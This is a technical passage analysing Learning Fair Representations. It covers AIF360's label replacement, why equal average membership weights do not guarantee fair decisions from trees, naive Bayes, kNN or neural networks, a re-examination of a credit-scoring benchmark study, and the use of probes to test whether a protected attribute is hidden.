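To avoid this, the user has to keep a copy of the original label column and put it back by hand before training. AIF360 lists an option for label changes under optimized preprocessing, a related method, but not under LFR. The problem doesn't arise in Fairlearn or in AIF360's scikit-learn version, where the transform method takes only features and a separate method makes predictions. If a paper reports using "LFR from AIF360" without saying which labels it used, its classifiers could therefore have been trained on either kind.

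FairDiverse's code expects the label to be the last non-sensitive column of the training data, so the transformation seems to rebuild the label along with the features. The line meant to select that column also appears to select the last row instead, which would make the prediction term meaningless. This is worth checking before using FairDiverse.

### Where the parity proof stops

With the original labels restored, the vendor can train a real classifier, but it may not be fair. The proof that equal average membership weights give equal average scores covers any score that is a weighted sum of those weights, but not a nonlinear score or a decision made by comparing a score with a cut-off.

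Suppose LFR has two prototypes, an upper and a lower one, and produces these weights for 200 past borrowers:

| | People | Weight on the upper prototype | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Group B, first half | 50 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Group B, second half | 50 | 0.9 | 40 |

The average weight is 0.5 in both groups, so Lz is zero and the representation is perfectly fair by LFR's measure. If the bank approves everyone whose weight is above 0.7, it accepts 0% of group A and 50% of group B. If it lowers the cut-off to 0.3, it accepts 100% of group A and still 50% of group B, so the same representation can favour either group depending on the cut-off.

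A bank that lends to anyone more likely than not to repay will make the same decisions as the cut-off at 0.7, because the repayment rates at the three weights are 20%, 40% and 80%. LFR's own predictions can also lead to these decisions. With prototype scores of 0.075 and 0.825, the borrowers get scores of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75. The mean score is 0.45 in both groups, as the proof requires, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves nobody in group A and half of group B.

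In a worse case, everyone in one group has a weight of 0.69, while 97% of the other group have 0.71 and the rest have close to 0. The average weights match, but a cut-off of 0.7 separates the groups almost completely. A low Lz therefore puts no useful limit on the parity gap in decisions.

Even logistic regression isn't covered. Its weighted sum of the inputs has the same mean in both groups, but it passes that sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. If the curve is centred at a weight of 0.7 and is fairly steep (a slope of 10), the mean probability for the example in the table above is 0.12 for group A and 0.44 for group B.

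Zemel and colleagues note that the property "follows from the linear classification approach", so their promise about any classification algorithm is too strong for membership weights. Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide makes a more cautious claim about a related tool, which removes the correlation between the protected attribute and the other columns. According to the guide, non-linear relationships may remain, and the tool will probably suit linear models best. Weerts objected to calling LFR a "fair representation learner" because the name suggests that the output is fair in some meaningful way, and Fairlearn released the class under a more neutral name.

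The problem comes from weights that are not close to 0 or 1. If everyone belonged entirely to one prototype, equal average weights would mean that equal shares of each group belonged to each prototype, and no classifier could tell the groups apart. In the table, by contrast, a weight of 0.5 identifies a member of group A with certainty. LFR's loss compares the groups' average weights but has no term that makes their spreads match.

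### Drawing one prototype at random

If the vendor sees only a randomly drawn prototype, the protection extends to every classifier. Whatever model the vendor trains, it amounts to a list of K numbers, where h(k) is the chance that it approves someone who arrives as prototype k. The approval rate in the protected group is then

Σₖ M⁺ₖ h(k)

and in the other group it is the same sum with M⁻ₖ. When the average weights are equal, so are the expected approval rates. When they are only nearly equal, the rates differ by at most ½ Lz, by the same argument that limited the gap in mean scores. Here the bound applies to actual decisions. The choice of classifier hardly matters either, because with a single column of K categories there is little to learn beyond the repayment rate in each.

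Among the 200 borrowers, half of group A draws the upper prototype. In group B, the first half draws it 10% of the time and the second half 90%, which also averages 50%. Of the 100 people expected to draw the upper prototype, 57 repaid, compared with 33 of the 100 expected to draw the lower one. The bank approves borrowers who draw the upper prototype, so it accepts half of each group.

Accuracy falls because the draw throws away information. The cut-off at 0.7 classified 140 of the 200 borrowers correctly, or 70%. With the draw, the bank correctly approves 57 people and correctly refuses 67, for an accuracy of 62%. Refusing everyone would have been correct for 55% of borrowers.

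The other drawback is that the draw can treat identical individuals differently. LFR cannot distinguish between the 100 members of group A, but the draw gives about 50 of them a loan and refuses the rest. Any two of them have an even chance of getting different decisions. Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness permits this because identical people still get identical probabilities, but many applicants would find it hard to accept that a lottery decided their case.

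The guarantee also holds only for one draw per person. Suppose a borrower applies to two banks, each gets a fresh draw, and the banks share their data. Both draws are "upper" for 25% of group A but for 41% of group B (the average of 0.1² and 0.9²). Enough draws would reveal the weights. For the guarantee to hold, the data owner has to draw once, store the result and give every vendor the same one, and the vendors mustn't have other information about the applicant.

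A data owner who can't accept a lottery could release only the index of each person's nearest prototype. Identical people in the same group then get identical treatment, and the vendor still receives a single category, so the argument about h(k) still applies. But Lz no longer measures the relevant difference between groups, because LFR equalised the average weights, not the share of each group nearest to each prototype. The data owner would have to count those shares and use them instead of the average weights.

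In practice, vendors mostly receive weights or reconstructions, and the type of classifier matters for those. One can predict a good deal from how each classifier works, but tests on real LFR output are needed to show which predictions matter.

### Decision trees

The counterexample applies most directly to decision trees, because each test in a tree compares one column with a cut-off. Given the 200 borrowers, a standard tree would first cut between 0.5 and 0.9, because that separates those who repaid from those who didn't better than a cut between 0.1 and 0.5. Many implementations put the cut halfway, at 0.7.

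Trees are also unaffected by scale, so a tree can split between 0.501 and 0.502 as easily as between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose LFR gives every woman a weight of 0.501 and every man 0.502. Lz is 0.002, so the gap in LFR's mean scores can't exceed 0.001. But if 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid, a tree that splits at 0.5015 approves every man and no woman, just as the bank's model that used only sex did.

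Real output would vary within each sex, so the separation would be less clean. LFR-DT will probably still have a larger parity gap than LFR's own scores, especially when LFR has placed people close together without quite equalising the groups. Limiting the depth of the tree or requiring large leaves may not help, because a single split with thousands of people on each side can produce the gap. Rounding the weights to two decimals before release would remove the difference in this example. Values on either side of a rounding boundary would still round to different numbers, so the parity gap needs measuring again after rounding.

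When LFR uses two prototypes, every reconstructed column that varies is a linear function of the same weight. A decision tree trained on these reconstructions and AIF360's replaced labels therefore needs only one split, on any of those columns, to reproduce LFR's decisions exactly.

### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes assumes that columns are independent within each class, but LFR's columns are strongly dependent. With two prototypes, for example, the second weight is one minus the first, so naive Bayes counts the same information twice.

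The common version of naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each column within each class. In the 200-borrower example, when given only the weight on the upper prototype, it estimates a 79% chance of repayment for a borrower at 0.9, close to the true 80%. Given both weights, it counts the same evidence twice and estimates 95%. Given 18 columns reconstructed from two prototypes, it would count that evidence 18 times and estimate nearly 100%.

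Exaggerated probabilities don't always change decisions, but they can when one class is much larger than the other. Suppose 24% of people have high incomes, as in the Adult dataset, and a certain weight is twice as common among high earners as among the rest. The correct probability of a high income for someone with that weight is 39%, so the prediction is "low". If naive Bayes counts the evidence twice, the probability becomes 56% and the prediction is "high".

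As evidence is repeated, the base rate has less influence on the prediction. LFR-NB may therefore still make favourable predictions on Adult after other classifiers have begun to predict "low income" for everyone. That could give it better balanced accuracy but also a larger parity gap, since predicting the same outcome for everyone leaves no gap. Its probabilities are unsuitable for decisions that depend on their size, such as setting an interest rate. Dropping one membership weight removes the exact duplication when K is 2, but with more prototypes the remaining weights are still related.

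### K-nearest neighbours

K-nearest neighbours relies entirely on distances. LFR shrinks distances unevenly, which can change who a person's nearest neighbours are, whereas shrinking them all by the same factor would not. With savings prototypes at 0 and 2, people with savings of 3 and 10 get weights on the upper prototype of 0.9997 and almost exactly 1, so they are nearly identical in LFR's output. People with savings of 0.9 and 1.1 get weights of 0.40 and 0.60, so they are hundreds of times further apart than the first pair.

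Many people can therefore end up in tight clumps near a prototype, or near the middle if Az is high. Inside a clump, the k nearest neighbours are roughly a random selection. Suppose 30% of the people in a clump repaid and the features no longer show which people did. With k = 5, approval requires at least three of the five neighbours to have repaid, which happens by chance 16% of the time. With k = 1, the bank approves 30% of the clump at random. With k = 51, it approves almost nobody. If the representations are exactly equal, software may break the tie by row order, giving everyone the same neighbours and the same arbitrary decision.

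A small k on collapsed data would be easy to mistake for success, because the predictions vary and the parity gap is close to zero. The gap is small only because the predictions are random, so both groups are approved at about the same rate. Balanced accuracy shows the failure. It is about 0.5, because people who would repay are approved no more often than people who would default.

Collapse doesn't guarantee parity, however. If all the women are at 0.501 and all the men at 0.502, each woman's nearest neighbours are women and each man's are men, so LFR-kNN will learn the two groups' repayment rates, as the tree did. The outcome depends on whether the differences left inside a clump are related to the protected attribute.

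### Multilayer perceptrons

A multilayer perceptron can combine its inputs in ways that a linear model can't, so it is the classifier best able to recover the group information LFR left in the data. For the 200 borrowers, two hidden units are enough to identify each borrower's group. One computes max(0, m − 0.5), where m is the weight on the upper prototype, and the other computes max(0, 0.5 − m). Their sum is 0 for everyone in group A and 0.4 for everyone in group B.

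The network will learn units like these only if knowing the protected attribute helps to predict the label, which it often does when base rates differ between groups and the other features have lost detail. A larger network, more training data and longer training should all make such units more likely, so a representation that looks safe with a small network may not be safe with a larger one.

The opposite failure is just as plausible. If people's membership weights differ only in the third decimal, the network needs very large internal weights to react to them. Training normally starts from small internal weights, and many setups penalize large ones, so the easiest thing to learn is the overall base rate. On Adult, that means giving everyone a probability of about 0.24 of having a high income, which becomes a prediction of low income at a cut-off of 0.5.

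Standardising the inputs, a common step with neural networks, can decide which of these two failures occurs. It stretches a difference of 0.001 back to full size, so the network can learn the same cut as the tree. LFR-MLP could therefore be constant in one study and clearly unequal in another, with the same LFR output and the same network. Anyone testing it should run it with and without standardised inputs, and from several random starts, before drawing a conclusion about either LFR or the network.

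## Test results for decision trees, naive Bayes, multilayer perceptrons and k-nearest neighbours

The most direct evidence on these four classifiers comes from credit scoring. In *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problem*, Giang Thi Thu, Doan and Le Quy (2024) trained all four on six credit datasets, with and without LFR.

### Six datasets and one split

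| Dataset | Records used | Test records | What the model predicts | Accuracy of always naming the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 678 | 204 | approval of a card application | 0.559 |
| Credit card clients | 30,000 | 9,000 | default next month | 0.779 |
| Credit scoring | 8,755 | 2,627 | good credit | 0.913 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 300 | good credit | 0.697 |
| Home Credit | 8,602 | 2,581 | payment difficulty | 0.940 |
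| PAKDD | 38,896 | 11,669 | bad credit | 0.735 |

Credit card clients is the Taiwanese dataset that Navya and colleagues used. Home Credit originally had 307,511 records, but cleaning removed all except 8,602.

Giang Thi Thu and colleagues used sex as the protected attribute in every test. They split each dataset once, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and ran the classifiers with scikit-learn's default settings. They used AIF360 for LFR but don't report the number of prototypes or the values of Ax, Ay and Az. They also don't say whether they trained the classifiers on the recorded labels or on the ones that AIF360's main version substitutes.

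On three of the datasets, the "positive" class is the bad outcome, such as a default. This changes the sign of a parity gap but not its size, so the next table gives absolute values. It again uses the version of the equalized odds gap that runs from 0 to 2.

| | Balanced accuracy | with LFR | Parity gap | with LFR | Equalized odds gap | with LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credit approval** | | | | | | |
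| Decision tree | 0.765 | 0.506 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.117 | 0.038 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.763 | 0.536 | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.118 |
| MLP | 0.704 | 0.552 | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.143 | 0.179 |
| kNN | 0.649 | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.064 | 0 |
| **Credit card clients** | | | | | | |
| Decision tree | 0.613 | 0.580 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
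| MLP | 0.611 | 0.451 | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.088 | 0.037 |
| kNN | 0.544 | 0.497 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| **Credit scoring** | | | | | | |
| Decision tree | 0.976 | 0.467 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.879 | 0.468 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.113 | 0.064 |
| MLP | 0.992 | 0.500 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |
| kNN | 0.845 | 0.467 | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| **German credit** | | | | | | |
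| Decision tree | 0.595 | 0.569 | 0.049 | 0.017 | 0.181 | 0.133 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.660 | 0.486 | 0.002 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.136 |
| MLP | 0.610 | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.129 | 0 |
| kNN | 0.535 | 0.547 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| **Home Credit** | | | | | | |
| Decision tree | 0.537 | 0.519 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
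| kNN | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |
| **PAKDD** | | | | | | |
| Decision tree | 0.524 | 0.495 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.509 | 0.503 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| MLP | 0.512 | 0.499 | 0.066 | 0.003 | 0.134 | 0.015 |
| kNN | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| **Mean of the six** | | | | | | |
| Decision tree | 0.668 | 0.522 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.078 | 0.064 |
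| Naive Bayes | 0.645 | 0.496 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| MLP | 0.655 | 0.500 | 0.051 | 0.010 | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| kNN | 0.597 | 0.503 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.032 |

One entry differs from the published table: the parity gap of ordinary kNN on Credit approval is 0.0105 here, while the published value is 0.1051, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. The other figures in the same row fit only one set of counts, in which the model approved 25 of 65 women (38.5%) and 52 of 139 men (37.4%), a gap of 0.0105.

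LFR reduced the parity gap in 16 of the 24 comparisons and increased it in six, four of them with naive Bayes. Balanced accuracy fell in 20 of the 24. With LFR, 15 of the models were no better than a classifier that ignores its input, and only three had a balanced accuracy above 0.55.

### What the perfect scores consist of

LFR-MLP has parity and equalized odds gaps of exactly zero on Credit scoring, German credit and Home Credit, as does LFR-kNN on Credit approval. All four models have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and their plain accuracy shows that each made the same prediction for everyone. On Credit scoring, LFR-MLP classified 91.3% of customers correctly, which is the share with good credit, so it rated everyone a good risk. It did the same on German credit, and LFR-kNN refused every card application on Credit approval.

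On Home Credit, LFR-NB and LFR-kNN predicted that no client would have trouble paying, with 94% accuracy. LFR-MLP predicted that every client would, with 6% accuracy. All three have a parity gap of zero, although a bank using LFR-NB or LFR-kNN would lend to every client and one using LFR-MLP would lend to none.

Some of the other models were nearly constant. The published rates for Credit approval are precise enough to recover the number of people behind them. The test set had 204 applicants, 90 of whom had actually been approved.

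| | Approved without LFR | Correctly | Approved with LFR | Correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 87 | 65 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive Bayes | 67 | 56 | 10 | 8 |
| MLP | 85 | 58 | 13 | 11 |
| kNN | 77 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

LFR-DT approved only one of the 204 applicants, a woman, which produced its parity gap of 0.015. LFR-MLP approved 6 women and 7 men. Its equalized odds gap was larger than the ordinary network's because it approved 23% of the women who should have been approved but only 8% of the men who should have been.

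A simple lottery, though no bank should use one, provides a baseline for how much accuracy a method can reasonably lose in reducing the parity gap. Suppose a bank uses an ordinary decision tree for a randomly chosen half of its applicants and rejects the other half without assessing them. The parity gap halves, and so does the amount by which balanced accuracy exceeds 0.5. Averaged over the six datasets, that would give a gap of 0.020 and a balanced accuracy of 0.584. LFR-DT has about the same gap but a balanced accuracy of only 0.522, so its smaller gap doesn't justify its loss of accuracy. The same is true of LFR-MLP and LFR-kNN, which also do worse than the matching lotteries. LFR-NB has a larger average gap than ordinary naive Bayes.

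### Results worse than guessing

Nine of the LFR models have a balanced accuracy below 0.5, and in some cases the shortfall is too large to be chance. On Credit scoring, LFR-NB refused 152 customers, all of whom were good risks. The probability of finding no bad risks among 152 customers picked at random from that test set is less than one in a million. On Credit card clients, LFR-MLP predicted default for 11% of the people who defaulted and 21% of the people who didn't. Reversing all its predictions would have raised its balanced accuracy from 0.451 to 0.549.

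Scoring reliably below 0.5 takes information about the outcome, used in the wrong direction, which is surprising in a model trained on correct labels.

AIF360's label replacement would explain it. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues describe passing the transformed dataset to the classifiers, which may therefore have trained on LFR's predictions instead of the true labels. If LFR fitted badly, those predictions could be nearly constant, or even negatively correlated with the true labels, and the classifiers would learn to reproduce them.

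Two more results on Home Credit suggest that the training labels were faulty. Only about 6% of clients had payment difficulties, so a network that couldn't tell people apart should have predicted "no difficulty" for all of them. LFR-MLP instead predicted "difficulty" for everyone, as it would if most of its training labels had been "difficulty". LFR-NB and LFR-kNN also have no value for ABROCA, a measure that compares the two groups across every possible cut-off and needs a probability for each class. Ordinary naive Bayes has a value, even though its predictions on this dataset were also constant. Missing values would be expected if the training labels were all the same, a fault that Badran and colleagues found in AIF360's LFR output at default settings.

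Replaced labels are the most likely explanation, though this evidence doesn't prove it. The test labels, however, must have been the recorded ones, because the accuracy of the constant models matches the real class shares.

If the labels were replaced, the Home Credit results also imply that LFR was fitted more than once, because a single fit can't produce training labels that are all "no difficulty" for two classifiers and mostly "difficulty" for a third. Some of the differences between the four classifiers may therefore come from differences between the fits.

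The pattern is different for credit scoring, where LFR-DT and LFR-kNN have identical results on every measure except ABROCA. Each refused 443 customers, of whom 25 were bad risks. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree on so many figures unless LFR left very little to learn, perhaps a few tight clusters of people or one simple rule that separates the replaced labels. A copying error in the table is also possible.

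Unscaled features may be one reason why so much of the output collapsed. The study doesn't mention standardising, and several of the datasets include amounts of money. Suppose a client's income is 100,000 and random starting values between 0 and 1 give two prototypes incomes of 0.4 and 0.5. The squared distances then differ by about 20,000, so the softmax gives the second prototype practically all the weight, as it does for everyone else with a large income. Small movements of the prototypes change nothing, which leaves the optimiser with a gradient of almost zero.

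### The favourable reading of LFR-MLP

Giang Thi Thu and colleagues conclude that LFR-MLP and AdaFair, a method described below, are "notable methods that outperform others across multiple datasets". They also write that traditional and fairness-aware models don't differ significantly in accuracy or balanced accuracy, though they don't report a significance test.

The figures for LFR-MLP don't support either statement. It predicted the same class for everyone on three datasets and for almost everyone on PAKDD. On a fifth dataset it approved 13 of 204 applicants, and on a sixth it did worse than guessing. Its best balanced accuracy on any dataset was 0.552. On Credit scoring, the same type of network without LFR reached 0.992 with a parity gap of only 0.030. Because that network predicted credit status almost perfectly, its gap must be close to the true difference in base rates. LFR therefore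 had little inequality to remove on this dataset, and using it risked a large loss of accuracy.

Their comments on the individual datasets are more cautious than the summary. They note LFR-kNN's very low balanced accuracy on Credit approval and call LFR "disappointing" on Credit scoring. The summary seems to be based on a count of first places on the fairness measures, and a constant classifier ranks first on nearly all of those measures.

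### Can the study rank the four classifiers?

LFR-DT has the highest mean balanced accuracy of the four classifiers, 0.522, and the other three are within half a percentage point of 0.5. It also produced the two best LFR results in the study, 0.580 on Credit card clients and 0.569 on German credit. This fits the expectation that trees can use small differences that other classifiers miss. Using those differences also risks widening the parity gap, and on Credit card clients the gap was 0.048 for LFR-DT, against 0.031 for the ordinary tree.

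LFR-NB also behaved partly as expected. Its predictions were constant only on Home Credit, and its parity gap was larger than that of ordinary naive Bayes on four datasets. But the extra favourable predictions didn't improve its balanced accuracy. The largest increase in the gap, from 0.002 to 0.059 on German credit, could be due to chance, which typically moves the gap by about 0.06 on a test set of that size. On Credit approval, with 65 women, chance moves it by about 0.07. None of the ordinary classifiers had a gap much larger than chance would typically produce on either dataset.

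LFR did the least harm with kNN on German credit, apparently because it changed little. LFR-kNN caught 22 of 91 bad risks, the same number as ordinary kNN, and approved 178 good customers instead of 173. Its parity gap was 0.057 instead of 0.064.

Chance matters less on the larger datasets. With 9,000 test records, LFR-DT's 0.580 on Credit card clients is clearly better than guessing and than the other three LFR models. But one can't tell whether this lead comes from the decision tree itself or from an LFR fit that happened to be better. With a different split or random start, another classifier might have come first.

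On two of the six datasets, Home Credit and PAKDD, no classifier exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.54 even without LFR. There was almost no predictive performance for LFR to preserve or remove, so these datasets can't help rank the classifiers. On the other four, LFR reduced mean balanced accuracy from 0.737 to 0.530 for decision trees and from 0.729 to 0.501 for MLPs.

The default settings limit the conclusions further. A default tree in scikit-learn grows until it can't usefully split any more, and default kNN uses five neighbours. Limiting the tree, using 50 neighbours or standardising the network's inputs could each change the ranking of the classifiers. A working set of LFR weights could also change it, and matters more than any of these. The study is good evidence that running AIF360's LFR and then a default classifier, without inspecting the output, tends to produce useless models,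 but it is not good evidence about which of the four classifiers works best on a well-fitted representation.

A study could rank the four classifiers by fitting LFR several times on each of many splits, restoring the recorded labels, and training all four on the same output each time. Comparing the classifiers within each fit would keep a bad LFR fit from putting only some of them at a disadvantage.

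### Other fairness methods on the same data

Other methods did better on the same splits, which suggests that the failures came from LFR and not from the datasets. The disparate impact remover, another pre-processing method, shifts each feature's values so that the two groups' distributions match, while keeping the order of people within each group. AdaFair, an in-processing method, trains a sequence of simple models and, after each one, gives more weight to the cases treated unfairly so far, while aiming for low balanced error. Agarwal's method, also in-processing, turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems in which some errors count more than others.

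| | Mean balanced accuracy | Mean parity gap | Mean equalized odds gap | Datasets with balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remover, decision tree | 0.638 | 0.031 | 0.085 | 0 |
| Remover, naive Bayes | 0.668 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 1 |
| Remover, MLP | 0.636 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Remover, kNN | 0.593 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0 |
| AdaFair | 0.664 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 3 |
| Agarwal's method | 0.639 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 1 |

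(For the remover with kNN on Home Credit, the study prints a parity gap of −8.830, which is impossible. It has probably lost an exponent, and the means here count it and the matching equalized odds gap as zero.)

With an MLP, the remover cut the average parity gap from 0.051 to 0.016, while balanced accuracy fell only from 0.655 to 0.636. The matching lottery would have lowered balanced accuracy to about 0.55. The remover also raised the balanced accuracy of naive Bayes on Credit approval from 0.763 to 0.826, but the average gap for naive Bayes rose, as it did with LFR. With decision trees, the remover did only slightly better than the lottery.

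AdaFair had the best balanced accuracy of any model on Credit approval (0.854), Credit card clients (0.639) and Credit scoring (0.993), with parity gaps of 0.061, 0.005 and 0.032. On the other three datasets it gave everyone the same prediction, though its overall results were still far better than LFR's. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues say it improved accuracy and achieved fairness on five of the six datasets, but those five include Home Credit and PAKDD, two of the three where its predictions were constant.

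### LFR with other classifiers

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, tested LFR with logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They used Fairlearn's LFR, so this test avoids the label problem. The classifiers predicted whether people in Alabama earned more than $50,000, using 2018 US Census Bureau survey data. The protected attribute was gender, race and age in turn.

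They fitted LFR on 80% of the data, transformed all of it, trained each classifier on the result and measured accuracy and fairness on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for 19 values of the trade-off parameter, from 0.01 to 1, and averaged over three random seeds. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on the raw features, on the output of Fairlearn's correlation remover and on the internal representations of their own model, FairTFM. FairTFM is a tabular foundation model, a recent type of model. It trains once, on artificial tables, and then makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. During training, a penalty discourages it from encoding whichever column serves as the protected attribute.

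With XGBoost as the classifier and gender as the sensitive attribute, FairTFM's representations gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than LFR's. Kenfack and colleagues report a similar trend for the other classifiers and attributes. They show the LFR results only as curves, so it is hard to judge how much worse LFR did.

The range of settings may also have put LFR at a disadvantage. If the parameter varied was the fairness weight Az, its highest value, 1, was only Fairlearn's default, and ten of the 19 settings were 0.1 or lower. The paper describes the low end of the range as the high-fairness end, but a small Az makes LFR less fair. The paper also doesn't give the number of prototypes. With Fairlearn's default of two, each classifier would have received a single number per person, compared with 192 in FairTFM's representation.

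The correlation remover shows more clearly why the classifier matters. It worked best with logistic regression because it removes only linear relationships. With XGBoost, it made fairness much worse when gender was the protected attribute, which tests with logistic regression alone would not have revealed.

In the same paper, the type of classifier made little difference to the parity gap when no fairness method was used. Over 120 census tasks, the average gap was 0.116 for XGBoost, 0.113 for random forests, 0.107 for logistic regression and 0.106 for kNN. The gaps varied far more from task to task, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. On 12 further tasks, from datasets such as Adult and German credit, kNN had a smaller gap than the other three, at 0.065 against about 0.10. But its AUC was also lower, at 0.664 against about 0.80, and its weaker predictions probably explain part of the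 smaller gap.

On those 12 tasks, Kenfack and colleagues also combined XGBoost with Agarwal's method. At the best setting, the parity gap fell from 0.100 to 0.062 and accuracy fell from 0.780 to 0.777. The AUC dropped from 0.803 to 0.695 because the method chooses at random among several models, which makes its scores poor for ranking people. For a bank that needs only yes-or-no decisions, this reduction in the parity gap sacrifices much less performance than any reduction LFR achieved in the credit-scoring study.

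### Testing a representation against many classifiers

If one classifier behaves fairly on a representation, that is only weak evidence that another will. De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025), in *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning*, replace the original columns with a few weighted sums of them. They choose the sums to maximise covariance with the label, with a penalty for covariance with the protected attribute. On Adult, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced the squared covariance with the protected attribute from 0.135 to 0.002 and the squared covariance with the label from 0.323 to 0.203. On German credit, the two figures fell from 0.046 to 0.006 and from 0.095 to 0.087, respectively.

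The basic version of the method requires zero covariance between the representation and the protected attribute, which only makes the two groups' averages equal. This doesn't support their expectation that any model trained on the representation will be fair. Cut-offs, trees and networks can still produce different results for the two groups, as they can when LFR equalises average membership weights. A second version of the method uses a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships, so it suits those classifiers better.

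Their experiments also show that results from a single split can be very misleading. They averaged over three random splits when measuring the representations and seven when measuring predictions. On Adult, which is far larger than most of the credit datasets, the standard deviation of the covariance with the label was 0.159 over three splits, about half its average.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, ran the most demanding test of this kind, on their own method instead of LFR. FARE places each person in one of a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. This lets them calculate an upper limit on the parity gap of any classifier that uses the representation. On one representation of the Health data, a small neural network had an accuracy of 79.3% and a parity gap of 0.262, and the upper limit was 0.391 with 95% confidence.

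Another 24 classifiers of various types were then trained on that representation, half to be as accurate as possible and half to be as unfair as possible. Some of the models trained purely for accuracy, such as a support vector machine, had a larger gap than the original network. The deliberately unfair models had even larger gaps, but all 24 classifiers stayed below the limit.

LFR's membership weights and reconstructions have no such limit on decisions, so an organisation that releases them has to rely on tests, and must test more than the classifier it expects vendors to use. For statistical parity, the worst case is a vendor who predicts each person's protected attribute from the representation and approves people on that basis, so the most informative single test is to train a model to make that prediction.

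## Checking whether the protected attribute is hidden and the data can be reused

The main tool for checking LFR output is a probe, a model trained to predict the protected attribute from the representation. Comparing the two groups' average membership weights should come first, though, because it takes less work and a large difference already means that LFR has failed. After the probes, the representation should be tested on new tasks and on populations other than the one LFR was fitted to.

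### Comparing average weights

The data owner should recompute Lz on test data that was not used to fit LFR. Training pushes the groups' averages together on the training data, so a small Lz there may not hold for other people.

Chance alone produces some difference between the groups. In a German credit test set of 93 women and 207 men, if LFR assigned each person almost entirely to one of ten equally popular prototypes, Lz would be about 0.3 even if sex had nothing to do with the assignment. Shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing Lz each time shows whether the real value is larger than chance would typically produce.

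Zemel and colleagues report that, on the Adult test data, the two groups' average weights differed by at most 0.0027 on any single prototype, so Lz was at most 0.027 if the model had 10 prototypes and 0.081 if it had 30. Their conclusion that the representation has essentially forgotten the protected attribute is right if the vendor sees only one prototype per person, drawn at random. The best possible guess about a person's sex from one draw then has a balanced accuracy of ½ + ¼ Lz, which is at most 0.507 with 10 prototypes and 0.52 with 30. The conclusion doesn't follow if the vendor sees the weights themselves, because two groups with equal averages can still have differently spread weights, as the example of the 200 borrowers showed.

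The 2013 figures suggest that this gap in the argument matters. Zemel and colleagues report similar results on the other datasets, including German credit, which has only about 190 customers aged 25 or under. If people's weights differed much, averages over a group that small would differ by about two hundredths by chance alone. Differences of a few thousandths are likely only if everyone's weights were within a few hundredths of each other. A decision tree, or a network with rescaled inputs, can still use such small differences between people's weights.

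### What a probe can prove

A probe's balanced accuracy translates directly into a parity gap. Suppose a probe labels 60% of the men and 40% of the women as men. Its balanced accuracy is 0.6, and a vendor who approves everyone labelled as a man has a parity gap of 0.2. In general,

parity gap = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Shen and colleagues use the same relation to guarantee a limit on the parity gap. If the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.55, no classifier trained on the representation can have a parity gap above 0.10.

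Nobody knows whether they have trained the best possible probe. A probe that reaches 0.55 shows that a gap of 0.10 is possible, but a better probe might reach 0.70. A successful probe therefore proves that the attribute isn't hidden, while the strength of the evidence from a failed probe depends on how much effort went into training it.

Ordinary classifiers can also reveal that the representation leaks the protected attribute. *iFair* trained logistic regression on LFR output for Adult. With LFR tuned to predict the label, the parity gap was 0.25, compared with 0.19 on the original data, so some probe for the protected attribute must have a balanced accuracy of at least 0.625. With LFR tuned for consistency, the gap fell to 0.01, but the AUC was only 0.51, barely better than chance. Such a representation would pass any probe because it contains almost no information.

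### The 2013 probe, and what linear probes miss

The probe in the 2013 paper predicts the protected attribute as a weighted sum of the membership weights:

ŝₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖ uₖ

Zemel and colleagues fitted the coefficients u to make ŝ as close as possible to the true S. They compared the accuracy of ŝ with that of a linear predictor trained on the original features without the protected attribute. On all three datasets, the accuracy of ŝ was substantially closer to 0.5, which they treat as the level of random guessing. A bar chart shows the results without printed values.

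A baseline of 0.5 is wrong for these datasets because their groups differ in size. Two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so a probe that predicts "man" for everyone scores about 0.67 on the paper's measure. In German credit, about 81% of customers are over 25, so predicting "over 25" for everyone scores about 0.81. Balanced accuracy would be 0.5 in both cases.

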